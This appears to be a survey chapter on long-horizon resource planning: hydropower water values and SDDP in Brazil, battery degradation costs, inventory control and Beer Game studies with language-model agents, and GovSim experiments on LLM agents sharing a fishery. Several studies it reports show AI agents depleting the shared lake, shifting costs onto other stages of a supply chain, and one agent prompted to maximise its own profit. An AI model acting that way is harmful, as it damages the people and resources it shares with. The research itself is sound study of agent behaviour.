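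| Round | Water left (GWh) | First-season cost | Average second-season cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | €1.0 million | €4.0 million | €5.0 million |
| 2 | 32 | €2.6 million | €1.2 million | €3.8 million |
| 3 | 20 | €2.0 million | €1.5 million | €3.5 million |

A plan for many months works the same way. The forward pass draws random inflow sequences and records the reservoir levels they lead to. The backward pass starts with the last month, then calculates each earlier month's lines using those for the month after.

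Each line touches the true cost curve at one level and lies on or below it everywhere else, because an extra unit of water never saves more than the unit before it. Together, the lines give a lower limit for the total cost, while the forward simulations estimate what the current plan would cost. The original stopping rule ends the calculation when the lower limit falls within the margin of error of the simulated average. Brigatto and colleagues note that this rule can stop the calculation too early, and that no test can prove that a plan of realistic size is optimal.

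SDDP also doesn't fit some rules that protect other users of a river. *Impact of environmental constraints in hydrothermal energy planning* (Bueno, Diniz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a minimum release that changes once the reservoir passes a certain level. Such a jump can make one unit of water worth more than the unit before it, and the straight lines SDDP uses to estimate future cost may then be too high. Planners must either smooth the rule or use a slower method.

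Many models also allow a plan to break such a rule for a penalty, and Bueno and colleagues found that these penalties strongly affected the water values. If the penalty for missing a town's minimum flow is €100 per unit, the plan will include preventing a shortfall only if that costs no more than €100 per unit. At €10,000 per unit, the plan will start saving water for the town months ahead. The developer who sets the penalty therefore decides how much weight the town's water gets relative to cheap electricity.

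### Brazil's reservoirs

Hydropower supplied 57.7% of Brazil's electricity in 2025. The country has more than 160 hydroelectric plants, many of them in chains along the same river, and its reservoirs, when full, could meet average demand for more than three months. The official planning program, NEWAVE, has been in use for over 20 years and plans five years ahead in monthly steps, according to Bueno and colleagues. Their team included staff of Cepel, the research centre that developed NEWAVE. Shorter-term programs use NEWAVE's estimates of future cost to schedule the plants. The same calculations set the spot price of electricity, so an error in the water value affects both the schedule and the price.

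Brigatto and colleagues added 60 months to the five years they studied so that their plans wouldn't drain the dams in the fifth year. The extra months only give a value to the water left at the end of year five, and nobody carries out the decisions planned for them. Following official practice, the researchers sampled 200 inflow sequences in each forward pass and 30 possible inflows at every step of the backward pass. Over 120 months, this comes to roughly 700,000 small optimisation problems per round, and official runs take 30 to 50 rounds.

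Long-range planning has not prevented shortages. In 2001, after poor rains and years of too little investment in new plants and power lines, the government rationed electricity and told most consumers to cut their use by about a fifth.

Brazil later added risk aversion to the planning model, so that bad outcomes get more weight than their probability alone would give them. A common method combines the average cost over all scenarios with the average over the worst ones. *A Multicut Approach to Compute Upper Bounds for Risk-Averse SDDP* (2023) tests this on a simplified model of the Brazilian system, giving equal weight to the overall average and the average over the worst half. In the two-season example, where the worst half is the dry case, the same weights would raise the value of water from €125 to €162.50 per MWh when less than 20 GWh remains, and from €25 to €37.50 above that level.

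Risk aversion does not correct a biased forecast. During a series of severe droughts from 2013 to 2021, the official forecasts of river inflows were consistently too high. The forecasting model uses records going back to 1931 and assumes that inflows will return to their long-term average, so it overestimates them whenever a dry period persists. Machine learning has improved short-term inflow forecasts, but SDDP cannot use most of these models directly because it requires forecasts that depend linearly on past inflows.

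Suppose the forecast in the two-season example is 20 GWh too high in both cases. The planner then expects inflows of 40 or 100 GWh and no need for diesel power, so they value stored water at only €25 per MWh and use all of it in the first season. They expect a total cost of €2.5 million, but the average cost is €5 million, compared with €3.5 million under an accurate forecast. Giving equal weight to the average and the dry case would raise the estimated water value to €37.50, which is still less than the cost of gas power. Even a planner who considered only the dry case would value the water at €50, the same as gas power, because the inflow forecast for that case is also too high.

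Brigatto and colleagues proved a general version of this for a simplified system with one reservoir. An optimistic forecast never raises the water value, and it never reduces the amount released today at any reservoir level. The effect is greatest in dry periods, when each unit of water matters most.

Brazil's records fit this account. Plans made six months ahead sometimes overestimated the stored energy by about a third of the system's full capacity. In roughly four fifths of the months when reservoirs were at most 40% full, the operator ran thermal plants that were not in the model's plan, to save water. During the 2021 drought, these emergency measures cost consumers more than 3.8 billion US dollars. The records cannot prove that the forecasts caused the low reservoir levels, since other simplifications in the model and the operator's own decisions also affected them.

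To isolate the effect of the forecasts, the researchers built one plan with water values based on the official inflow forecasts and another with water values based on a corrected version, keeping everything else the same. They tested both plans on the same 2,000 simulated inflow sequences. The plan based on official forecasts led to power cuts in 10.3% of the sequences, compared with 0.9% for the corrected plan, and its average cost over five years was about seven times as high. That ratio depends partly on the model's large penalty for unmet demand. The test sequences also came from the corrected forecasting model, so the results depend on the correction being right.

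The official plan released only slightly more water each month from a given reservoir level, but by August of the third year its stored energy was lower by 10% of full capacity. It also started the thermal plants later and then had to use more of the expensive oil and diesel units.

Rain can hide this kind of error for years. Brazil's reservoirs recovered in 2022 and 2023, and actual storage moved closer to the plans even though the forecasting method had the same bias. The operator has responded to this bias by making the model more risk-averse, and it resets the level of caution every year through what Brigatto and colleagues call ad hoc procedures. The researchers did not test how much of the damage the added caution prevents.

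Power companies may not push for a better forecast either. In a simplified model of the electricity market, a typical hydropower producer's risk-adjusted income was 11% higher under the biased plan because scarcity raised prices.

### Reinforcement learning for reservoirs

Reinforcement learning can train on simulated rivers with sudden changes in the release rules, because it does not need the linear relationships that SDDP depends on. It can also use snow depth or weather forecasts without a separate equation for how each changes over time.

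Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi (2024), in *Fill-and-Spill*, trained four reinforcement-learning algorithms (DDPG, TD3 and two versions of SAC) to decide each month how much water to release from Folsom Reservoir in California, based on inflow records from 1955 to 2020. Folsom supplies farms, towns and a power station. To protect Sacramento from floods, operators must also keep up to 575,000 of its 966,000 acre-feet free in the wet season, so they sometimes have to release water in winter that farmers could have used in summer. The researchers concluded that TD3 and SAC could reliably meet the demands on the reservoir.

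Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Multiobjective Hydropower Reservoir Operation Optimization with Transformer-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the method to Lake Mead and Lake Powell on the Colorado River. Their software balanced power generation, income from water supply and the health of the river, measured by how far the flow strayed from an ecologically suitable level. Compared with another advanced method, it generated 10.11% more electricity, earned 4.10% more from water supply and reduced the flow deviation by 39.69%. None of the three objectives includes the water left in the lakes at the end, so only the limits on lake levels prevent the software from depleting the lakes.

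*State Representation Matters in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests software that runs a pumped-storage plant, which can pump water uphill when power is cheap and release it through a turbine when power is expensive. The upper reservoir holds 100,000 cubic metres and starts half full. Each hour, the software can pump or release up to 18,000 cubic metres or do nothing, and its reward is that hour's trading revenue. The study uses dynamic programming to calculate the highest possible profit as a benchmark, which is practical because there is only one reservoir.

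Pumping costs money immediately and earns nothing until the software releases the water, so the discount factor matters even over a single day. The plant loses 20% of the energy when pumping and 10% when generating, which leaves 72%, so the later price must be at least 1.39 times the earlier one for a sale to cover its cost. With a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, revenue a day away counts for 79% of its value, and the software would pump only if the later price were at least 1.77 times the earlier one. It would miss profitable trades between those two ratios even with an accurate model of the plant. With a factor of zero, it would never pump at a positive price.

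Pourahmadi and Boomsma use a method that lies between SDDP and reinforcement learning. They estimate the future value of water from simulated prices and inflows, using one straight line for each step instead of many. Their profit estimates improved by 20% when the line accounted for inflows as well as the reservoir level. The plan covers only a few days, and they value the water left at the end at the expected later price. A fixed price per unit works better here than in a fishery because water, unlike fish, does not reproduce, but it still overvalues water that is likely to spill.

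None of these studies tests a learned policy on a power system as large as Brazil's, and an operator that must maintain supply in a drought needs more than good average results. *Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that learned policies for power systems perform well on average but do not guarantee that a plant will deliver its scheduled power in the worst case. The paper proposes a two-layer controller in which one layer secures the scheduled commitment and the other learns only limited adjustments to how the pumps run, which can reduce wear. A national operator could similarly set a fixed minimum reserve of water and use a learned policy to manage the rest.

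### What does a battery cycle cost?

Energy stored in a battery has a value, as stored water does, but that value changes within hours. Zheng, Jaworski and Xu (2021), in *Arbitraging Variable Efficiency Energy Storage using Analytical Stochastic Dynamic Programming*, calculate it for every five-minute step of a day. Suppose one more MWh in the battery is worth $50, and the battery loses 10% of the energy when charging and another 10% when discharging. Charging then pays if the price is below $45, and discharging pays if it is above about $56. Between those prices, the battery should stay idle. To keep the plan from emptying the battery by the end of the day, they value the energy left at that point at $1,000 per MWh up to a required level and at nothing above it.

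These thresholds don't account for the battery's working life, which is also a stock that discharging depletes. An operator can protect it by adding a wear cost to each MWh discharged. In the example, a wear cost of $10 raises the discharge threshold from $56 to $66, and $50 raises it to $106, so the battery runs only when prices are very high.

Zheng and colleagues tested different charges using 2019 electricity prices from four zones in New York State. The first three columns of the table show their results for a New York City battery that stores 1 MWh and takes two hours to discharge. The last two columns add an illustration in which the battery lasts for 5,000 full discharges or 15 years, whichever comes first, and earns the same amount every year.

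| Charge for wear, per MWh | Revenue in a year | Full discharges in a year | Years in service | Revenue over its life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $11,400 | 470 | 10.6 | about $121,000 |
| $10 | $10,600 | 180 | 15 | about $159,000 |
| $30 | $8,800 | 80 | 15 | about $132,000 |
| $50 | $7,700 | 50 | 15 | about $116,000 |

The $10 charge avoids more than 60% of the use and gives up only 7% of the yearly revenue, because most of the skipped trades earned very little. The $50 charge saves cycles that the battery will never use before it fails from age, and in this illustration it earns less than having no charge. Zheng and colleagues report that a $50 charge cut the energy discharged across the four zones by more than 90% and revenue by only 30 to 40%. Their individual results vary more widely, from 86 to 96% for energy and from 25 to 49% for revenue. They chose the charges for the experiment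 rather than deriving them from actual battery wear.

Many studies set the charge for battery wear by dividing the battery's purchase or replacement price by the use it can withstand. He, Kar and colleagues (2019), in *Power System Dispatch with Marginal Degradation Cost of Battery Storage*, argue that this price should not determine daily operation, because the owner has already paid for the battery and its price does not change what the remaining cycles can earn. The real cost of using a cycle now is the later benefit the owner gives up. That cost depends on the rest of the power system, since a battery is worth more where the alternative is an expensive generator.

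They calculate this cost backwards from the end of the battery's life, much as an operator calculates water values. One part reflects the battery's shorter life and rises every year at the discount rate. At a 5% rate, a cycle that must earn at least $10 today must earn about $16 in ten years, because money that arrives later is worth less to the owner. The other part reflects the capacity the battery loses with use. That loss makes the battery less useful in every remaining year, so this part shrinks as fewer years remain.

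The model follows one battery until it wears out, so the argument against counting replacement cost is weaker for an owner who will always buy another. For that owner, heavy use brings the next purchase forward. If a new battery costs $100,000 and the discount rate is 5%, buying it a year earlier costs about $5,000, much less than the full purchase price.

Kumtepeli, Hesse and colleagues (2024), in *Depreciation Cost is a Poor Proxy for Revenue Lost to Aging*, measured how much money a battery's owner can lose when the charge for aging is based on the battery's purchase price. They simulated a battery that trades electricity until it has lost 20% of its capacity. Each simulated day, the software planned the next seven days of trading in 15-minute steps. A seven-day plan can't include revenue from ten years later, so the charge for aging has to represent it. The researchers gave the software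 an exact model of how the battery aged and varied only the charge.

If a battery costs $1,000, the usual method sets the cost of wear at $50 for each percentage point of capacity lost, which spreads the purchase price over 20 points. Without discounting, the most profitable wear cost was about six times as high, or $300 per point, because the battery could earn roughly six times its price over its life ($6,000 in this example). Suppose a day's trading earns $20 and uses up a tenth of a point. At $50 per point, the wear costs $5 and the trade looks profitable, but at $300 it costs $30 and the operator should wait. In some cases, setting the wrong wear cost reduced total profit by 30 to 50% compared with the best case.

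The best charge for wear was therefore roughly the purchase-based charge times the ratio of lifetime revenue to purchase price. At a 5% interest rate, that ratio and the best multiple both fell to about three because later revenue counted for less. The purchase-based charge can also be too high. If prices change and a $1,000 battery can earn only $500 over its life, each point is worth $25, and the owner should use the battery harder than its purchase price suggests.

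An operator cannot know a battery's lifetime revenue in advance. Kumtepeli and colleagues propose estimating it by averaging how much the battery earned per unit of capacity lost over the past year, and updating the charge for lost capacity after every plan. In their simulation, this gave a profit of €1,528.90 per kilowatt-hour of capacity, almost the same as the €1,529.30 from the best of the many fixed charges they tried.

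The simulation used one year of price data and assumed reliable price forecasts, which made the past a good guide to the future. In a real market, new batteries may compete for the same price peaks and reduce what each can earn. The average over the past year would then be too high for a while, and the operator would save cycles for opportunities that no longer exist. The method also assumes slow, steady aging, but some batteries start to lose capacity much faster after a certain point, and the average would reflect that change too late.

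## How well do AI agents plan inventory and supply over time?

A supply planner tries to sustain *service*, which means keeping the goods customers want available over time. Unlike fish, goods do not replenish themselves, so someone must order every unit, often weeks ahead. The planner holds *safety stock* for weeks when demand is high or a delivery is late, and also depends on goods already in transit and on suppliers with enough staff and machines to fill the next order.

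A supplier that gets a huge order one month and none the next may have too little capacity in the first month and too little income in the second. If it closes, it may not reopen, and such a closure is the closest equivalent in inventory planning to the collapse of a fish stock.

### Counting goods on order

The standard textbook method is the *base-stock* rule. The planner chooses a target S for all goods, whether they are on the shelf or still on their way, and each week orders what is missing:

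order = S − goods on hand − goods on order,

or nothing if the result is negative. A common formula for the target is S = μL + zσ√L, where μ is average weekly demand, L is the delivery time in weeks and σ measures how much demand varies from week to week. The first term covers average sales during the wait, and the second is the safety stock. The factor z depends on how much worse a shortage is than a surplus. With a demand of 100 a week, a σ of 30, four weeks' delivery and a missing unit that costs 19 times as much as a spare one, z is about 1.65 and S is about 500, of which 100 is safety stock.

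A planner who ignores goods already on order can order too much even when demand is constant. Suppose customers buy 100 units a week, delivery takes four weeks, and the planner wants 400 units on the shelf but finds only 300. In the first week, the planner orders 100 units to replace sales and another 100 to close the gap. The extra 100 won't arrive until week five, so the shelf is still 100 short in weeks two, three and four. Each week the planner sees the same gap and orders another 100 to fill it, which adds up to 400 extra units for a shortage of 100.

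| Week | Units on the shelf | Weekly order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 300 | 200 |
| 5 | 400 | 100 |
| 6 to 8 | 500, rising to 700 | 0 |
| 9 to 11 | 700, falling to 500 | 0 |
| 12 to 14 | 400, falling to 200 | 100, rising to 300 |
| 15 and 16 | 100 | 400 |

A planner who counted the goods in transit would have ordered 200 units once and 100 in each of the remaining weeks. Here the supplier gets orders for twice the normal amount for four weeks, none for six weeks, and later four times the normal amount, although customers bought 100 units every week.

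### The Beer Game

Business schools have long taught this problem with the *Beer Game*, a simulation in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player decides how much to order from the next stage up the chain. Shipments typically take two weeks. The players can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Players pay for goods they hold and for orders they can't yet fill, and they all try to keep the whole chain's cost low.

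In the standard version, customers want 4 units a week at first and 8 from the fifth week on. The retailer runs short and orders more than 8 to catch up. The wholesaler mistakes that larger order for real demand and adds a margin, and each supplier up to the factory does the same. This growth in order swings from one stage to the next is the *bullwhip effect*. Many players make it worse by forgetting about goods they have ordered but not yet received.

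### Thirty runs of the same game

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players in the game with language-model agents and ran each version 30 times, with 25 weeks per run. The last two rows of the table show the results of limiting the agents' spending and of training the model on the game.

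| Agents | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending limit | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B after training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Without any help, GPT-5 mini had 33% lower costs in a supply chain game than teams of Georgia Tech students, and Qwen-3 4B had 77% lower costs. Earlier studies found that students and experienced managers get similar results in this game. But some runs with GPT-5 mini cost more than twice the average, which matters because a company runs its supply chain only once. Customer demand was the same in every run, so the variation came from the agents.

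The retailer's orders varied little between runs. The differences grew at each stage up the chain and from week to week, because a slightly larger order changes the stock and backlog behind every later decision. Long and colleagues call this the *agent bullwhip* and divide the variance of an order into two parts:

total variance = variance due to demand + variance due to the agent.

Suppose the wholesaler orders an average of 8 units under one demand pattern and 12 under another, with a standard deviation of 3 in each case, and the two patterns are equally likely. Demand then contributes 4 to the variance in orders, and the agent contributes 9. Better information about customers mainly reduces the variance from demand. To isolate the variance from the agent, the researchers held demand at 4 units every week, and orders still varied widely at the upper stages of the supply chain.

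A common remedy for erratic answers is to ask the model the same question many times and use the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and 100 answers per order, and the results still differed substantially between runs. If a model tends to ignore goods in transit, most of its 100 answers will have the same flaw.

The spending limit worked better because it stopped agents from overreacting with huge orders. It capped each agent's total spending at twice the total customer demand, which a real company doesn't know in advance. A cap that is too low prevents the agent from responding to a real surge in demand. The size of the benefit is also uncertain, since the paper reports a 22% saving for Qwen-3 4B in this comparison but only 3% in an earlier one.

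Training reduced costs the most. The researchers had the model play groups of games and used reinforcement learning to strengthen the decisions that led to lower costs than in the group's other games. They trained one shared model on the experience of all four positions, although each copy later received only its own stock and order information. When they instead trained a separate model for each position on that position's own costs, the chain performed worse than with no training.

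The most successful version of the shared training also scored each order by that position's own later costs. Its advantage may therefore come more from the shared model than from the reward, and it does not show that agents must be rewarded for the whole chain's results.

The score also leaves out everything after week 25. An order placed in the last week arrives too late to affect it, and running out of beer in week 26 doesn't change it. As in the ten-season fishing plan, the stock left at the end has no value. A 25-week run is also too short to test whether agents drift off their task over hundreds of decisions.

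### Do agents count what is in transit?

In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether agents ignore goods on order. They ran each version of the game 32 times, with 20 weeks per game and customer demand drawn at random from 0 to 8 units. They compared two models built for step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, with the less capable DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1.

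They then estimated how much an agent cut its order for each extra unit on the shelf and for each extra unit in transit. The two numbers are equal for a planner who counts both fully. If an agent orders 0.4 units less per unit on the shelf but only 0.1 less per unit in transit, it is ignoring three quarters of the goods in transit. The agents gave goods in transit too little weight in every version of the experiment, even in teams made up entirely of the stronger models.

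Replacing all four agents with stronger ones did reduce costs, as the first column of figures shows.

| All four agents | Total cost, each sees only its own stage | Total cost, each sees every stage's stock and backlog |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 751 | 585 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 487 | 407 |
| GPT-4.1 | 642 | 586 |
| GPT-5 | 567 | 412 |

Replacing only one agent with a stronger model could raise the whole chain's cost. This happened when the stronger model ran the wholesaler, the distributor or the factory, even though that stage's own cost fell. As with the ten fleets that share a fishing ground, an agent that is better at reducing its own costs may do so by shifting them onto others. Jiang and colleagues add that the stronger agent still sees only distorted orders from downstream, so it uses its extra reasoning to react to noise. A stronger model at the retailer, which sees real customer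 demand, did make orders modestly more stable.

Sharing information removed this problem in their experiment, but agents that could see the whole chain also had an added instruction to make "globally optimal decisions", which may explain some of the gain. Long and colleagues got a less favourable result. Telling agents what customers were buying that week cut costs by 7 to 38%, depending on the model, but data on stock and goods in transit helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse.

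Jiang and colleagues also tested a simple formula that sets each stage's target from recent demand and subtracts deliveries on the way. It showed no significant bullwhip effect and no sign of neglecting goods in transit. Two reinforcement-learning systems trained for the game showed both problems. The researchers count the absence of these problems against the formula because they want a stand-in for human players, who make these mistakes, but a company that wants steady supply would count it in the formula's favor.

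Language models are imperfect stand-ins for people. The typical DeepSeek-V3 team had a variance of orders of about 19, close to the 20 of the typical human team in one earlier study. But a few human teams' orders varied so much that the human average was over 8,000, compared with 39 for the model. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) found the same pattern in nine experiments on business decisions. The older models it tested often reproduced the direction of a human bias but not the spread of human answers.

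### Buying once and buying every week

A model that handles a single purchase well may still manage a supply chain badly. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on both tasks. The single purchase is the *newsvendor problem*, in which a seller orders newspapers for one day and throws away any that are left. Suppose a newspaper costs $3 and sells for $12, and demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Each missed sale loses $9 of profit and each unsold newspaper wastes $3, so the seller should order enough to meet demand on 9/(9 + 3), or 75%, of days, which is 75 newspapers.

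People tend to order too close to the average, which is 50 here. The benchmark measures this with an anchoring factor that is 0 for the best order and 1 for the average. In one test, GPT-4.1 had a factor of about 0.4, equivalent to ordering 65 papers in this example. GPT-4o had a factor of 1 (50 papers), and DeepSeek-V3 had a factor of 1.375 (about 41 papers), which means DeepSeek-V3 adjusted in the wrong direction. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did not show this bias.

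In the Beer Game, however, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the worst bullwhip effect of the five models, with order swings 19 to 29 times as large at one stage as at the stage below. The newspaper-seller test starts afresh each day, so it does not involve goods in transit or the effect of today's order on next month's stock. A company that chose a model by its results on single purchases could have picked the least stable one for its supply chain.

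All these models are from 2025 or earlier. *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer ones in a version of the Beer Game in which the model runs only the retailer. Customer demand jumps from 100 to 400 units a week near the start. The other three stages follow a fixed formula, ordering the latest demand plus any shortfall in stock on hand and any backlog. They don't subtract goods in transit, so they make the mistake in the worked example. The table shows total costs for each way of prompting or organising each model.

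| Model | Simple step-by-step reasoning | Best method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25,400 | 19,400 | 56,100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53,600 | 30,900 | 54,700 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46,700 | 29,900 | 46,700 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21,200 | 19,900 | 46,700 |

With simple reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than the older DeepSeek-V3, and no method was best for every model. These rankings may not mean much, because the results have no measure of spread, and Long and colleagues found that identical runs can differ by half or more. The figure of 46,700 is also suspicious. Six of the seven methods tried with DeepSeek-V4-Pro came within 300 of it, and it appears again for one method each with DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5.2. Such different systems are unlikely to reach the same total by reasoning independently, so they may have used the same simple ordering pattern.

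### Combining a model with a rule

A base-stock rule always gives the same order for the same stock, so it avoids the variation between runs. But it relies on past demand and can't use a news report about a strike. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compares several ways to combine the rule with a language model. The model can estimate the demand and delivery times that go into the rule, or it can change the order the rule recommends. The rule in these tests also caps the order size so that one bad week doesn't cause a huge order.

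*SabreAgent* (2026) reports scores on this kind of benchmark, where higher is better. The rule alone scored 0.44 and Gemini 3 Flash alone scored 0.49. Combining them scored 0.50 when Gemini supplied the rule's inputs and 0.54 when Gemini could revise the rule's recommendation. These are averages, and the benefit of combining them varied widely. On one group of problems, the rule scored 0.11 and the combination 0.41, while on another both scored about 0.54. The model therefore seems to help most where the rule's assumptions fail.

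Another approach uses the language model only once, before the operation starts. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026), models write an ordering rule as code, which then runs without them. Managers can test such a rule on thousands of simulated years before adopting it, much as fisheries scientists test a harvest control rule.

### Lean stock and resilience

A *lean* operation holds as little spare stock as it can. Spare stock costs money every week and may help only once in several years, so a short test will usually make it look like waste.

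Suppose a company sells 100 units a week and keeps 400 spare units, which cost $100 a week to store, or $5,200 a year. About once in five years, its supplier closes for four weeks. Without the reserve, the company would lose 400 sales worth $100 each, or $40,000. The reserve therefore prevents an average loss of $8,000 a year, which is more than it costs. The supplier has an 89% chance of closing at least once in ten years, but roughly a 90% chance of staying open throughout a 26-week test. If it stays open, the reserve looks like $2,600 of unnecessary spending. A developer who picks the cheaper policy after one such test will therefore usually pick the one without the reserve.

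Lean operation can also make sense under the same figures. If the supplier closes less often than about once every eight years, the reserve costs more than it saves.

Holding more stock does not guarantee better service either. In another part of *AIM-Bench*, Zhao and colleagues had the models restock a single warehouse when both demand and delivery times were uncertain.

| Model | Average stock, in periods of demand | Share of periods with a shortage | Average cost |
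|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.4 | 25% | 332 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.1 | 29% | 542 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 6.8 | 26% | 649 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.7 | 54% | 794 |
| GPT-4o | 4.6 | 46% | 1,090 |

DeepSeek-V3 held the least stock and ran out more than half the time. Qwen-2.5-72B held four times as much and had about half as many shortages, at a lower total cost. GPT-4.1 matched Qwen's service level with about a third as much stock. GPT-4o held plenty of stock on average but still ran out in almost half the periods. Much of its stock must therefore have arrived at the wrong time.

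Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, tested how well four recent models handle disruptions. Each model ran an electronics importer for 26 weeks in 50 scenarios, with hidden problems such as port congestion, failing suppliers and canal closures. The model had to work out from noisy weekly reports what was going wrong, write down its diagnosis and place an order. On the scoring scale, 0 matches a base-stock rule that ignores the warning signs, and 1 matches a statistical program that sees the same reports but also knows the exact probabilities behind them.

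Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each detected 84 to 88% of the hidden problems, typically within a week. But their scores ranged from 0.62 to −0.23, and two of the four did worse than the rule that ignored the warnings. Those two detected problems slightly faster than the others and had the fewest shortages in the weeks they diagnosed correctly. Their decision records suggest they spent more on protection than it was worth.

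This can easily happen at the prices in the test. Sea freight costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks, air freight costs $15 and takes one, and each unit of missed demand costs $20. Flying in a unit that prevents a missed sale saves $5. Flying in an unneeded one wastes $11, even if it replaces a later sea shipment. Ignoring storage, air freight pays only if the shortage is at least 69% likely. Ordering extra stock early by sea is much cheaper protection, because the only added cost is storage.

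Models can also do too little. When port congestion lasted several weeks while demand rose, between 34 and 43% of the weeks that a model had diagnosed correctly still ended in a shortage. Some of these shortages were probably hard to avoid, since the worst problems are also the easiest to notice. Deb and Krishnan point out that the tempting choice, to stop ordering until the port clears, is the expensive one, because goods ordered during the congestion arrive just as it ends.

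The researchers left out scenarios that were too calm to separate good planning from bad, and 23 of the 50 in the test had at least three problems at once. This keeps the test from favouring lean stock, but the scores therefore don't measure how a model would do in an ordinary half-year.

*STOCKTAKE* also fixes every hidden event in advance, so the agent's orders cannot make a supplier fail. The Beer Game counts only stored goods and unfilled orders, not the overtime or layoffs that swings in orders can cause at the factory. An agent could therefore score well in either test with an ordering pattern that would drive a real supplier out of business.

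## Do language-model agents sustain a shared resource?

In the Beer Game, a stronger model could cut its own costs while raising the cost of the whole supply chain. Fleets that share a fishing ground face the same conflict, and the stock they damage may not recover. Several research groups have used small simulations to test whether software agents overuse a shared resource. The early studies used agents that learned by trial and error, and later ones used language models.

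### Learning to share by trial and error

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) built a video-game orchard for reinforcement-learning agents. Apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. Once agents have picked a patch bare, nothing grows there until the game restarts, which happens about every 1,000 steps. Each agent earns a reward only for the apples it collects, and the agents can't talk to each other.

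An agent alone in an orchard learned to harvest it sustainably. In groups, the agents were clumsy for roughly the first 900 games, and apples stayed plentiful. They then became so good at picking that they stripped the orchard about halfway through each game. At their worst, they collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random. The lone agent's success suggests that the groups failed because they shared the orchard, not because the algorithm couldn't account for future harvests.

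After about 1,500 games, the harvest recovered because conflict reduced the number of agents picking at any one time, which gave the apples time to grow back. Any agent could fire a beam that removed another from the game for 25 steps, and the agents learned to use it on their rivals when apples became scarce. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents learned much less sustainable behaviour.

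In another experiment, only one of twelve agents had the beam. It took over a territory, kept the others out, harvested the area sustainably and collected more apples than they did. By excluding the others, it had turned part of the commons into private property, so it also got the later apples when it held back. But inequality rose on maps where agents could shut one another out.

### Five agents and a lake

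Unlike the apple pickers, language models can negotiate. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test for them called GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation). Five agents, all running the same model, fish a lake that holds at most 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately and at the same time, then learn what everyone took and can discuss it. The remaining fish double before the next month, up to the 100-tonne limit, but if fewer than 5 tonnes remain, the fish do not recover. A game lasts up to twelve months. In two other versions with the same mathematics, shepherds share a pasture and factory owners share a river.

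The lake refills if 50 tonnes remain, so the five agents can take 50 tonnes a month, or 10 each, which gives each agent 120 tonnes over twelve months. If they empty the lake in the first month, each gets 20 tonnes and nothing afterwards.

An agent can still gain by taking more than its share. Suppose four agents take 10 tonnes each and the fifth takes 15. The remaining 45 tonnes grow to 90. To refill the lake, the group must again leave 50, so it can take only 40, or 8 each. After two months the fifth agent has 23 tonnes instead of 20, and the others have 18. Taking the extra 5 tonnes reduced the group's next catch by 10 tonnes, but only 2 of those came out of the fifth agent's share.

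Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of the three versions. The table shows the models that lasted twelve months at least once.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months (of 15) | Average months survived | Average catch per agent (120 is sustainable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 9.3 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 | 6.9 | 59 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 | 6.6 | 62 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 | 4.5 | 36 |
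| GPT-4 | 1 | 3.9 | 32 |

Many other models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B, never made the lake last the year and usually emptied it in the first month. The best survival rate was 8 out of 15 runs, or 53%. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. Fifteen runs are too few to rank the top three.

Without conversation, the four models with the highest survival rates overused the resource by 22% more. In most conversations, the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable catch. But the agents first talk after the first catch, so conversation cannot help a group that empties the lake in the first month.

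A suitable prompt may partly make up for agents being unable to talk to each other. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested GovSim agents that could not talk. Agents prompted to predict the others' moves before choosing their own reached a total catch of 207, while those prompted to work out how to divide the work based on their roles and the shared task reached 400.

Agreements between agents were also fragile. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents fish together for three months, then added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and the average catch fell by almost half. In some runs, the original four persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

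### Why did the lakes collapse?

An empty lake can be the result of four different failures, which call for different tests.

| Failure | What the agent does | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Gets the sustainable catch wrong | Ask for the number without any fishing |
| Foresight | Could work out the number but ignores later months | Let the agent fish alone |
| Cooperation | Foresees the loss but takes more because others bear most of it | Compare fishing alone with fishing in a group |
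| Consistency | Fishes well for a while and then stops doing so | Run the game for much longer |

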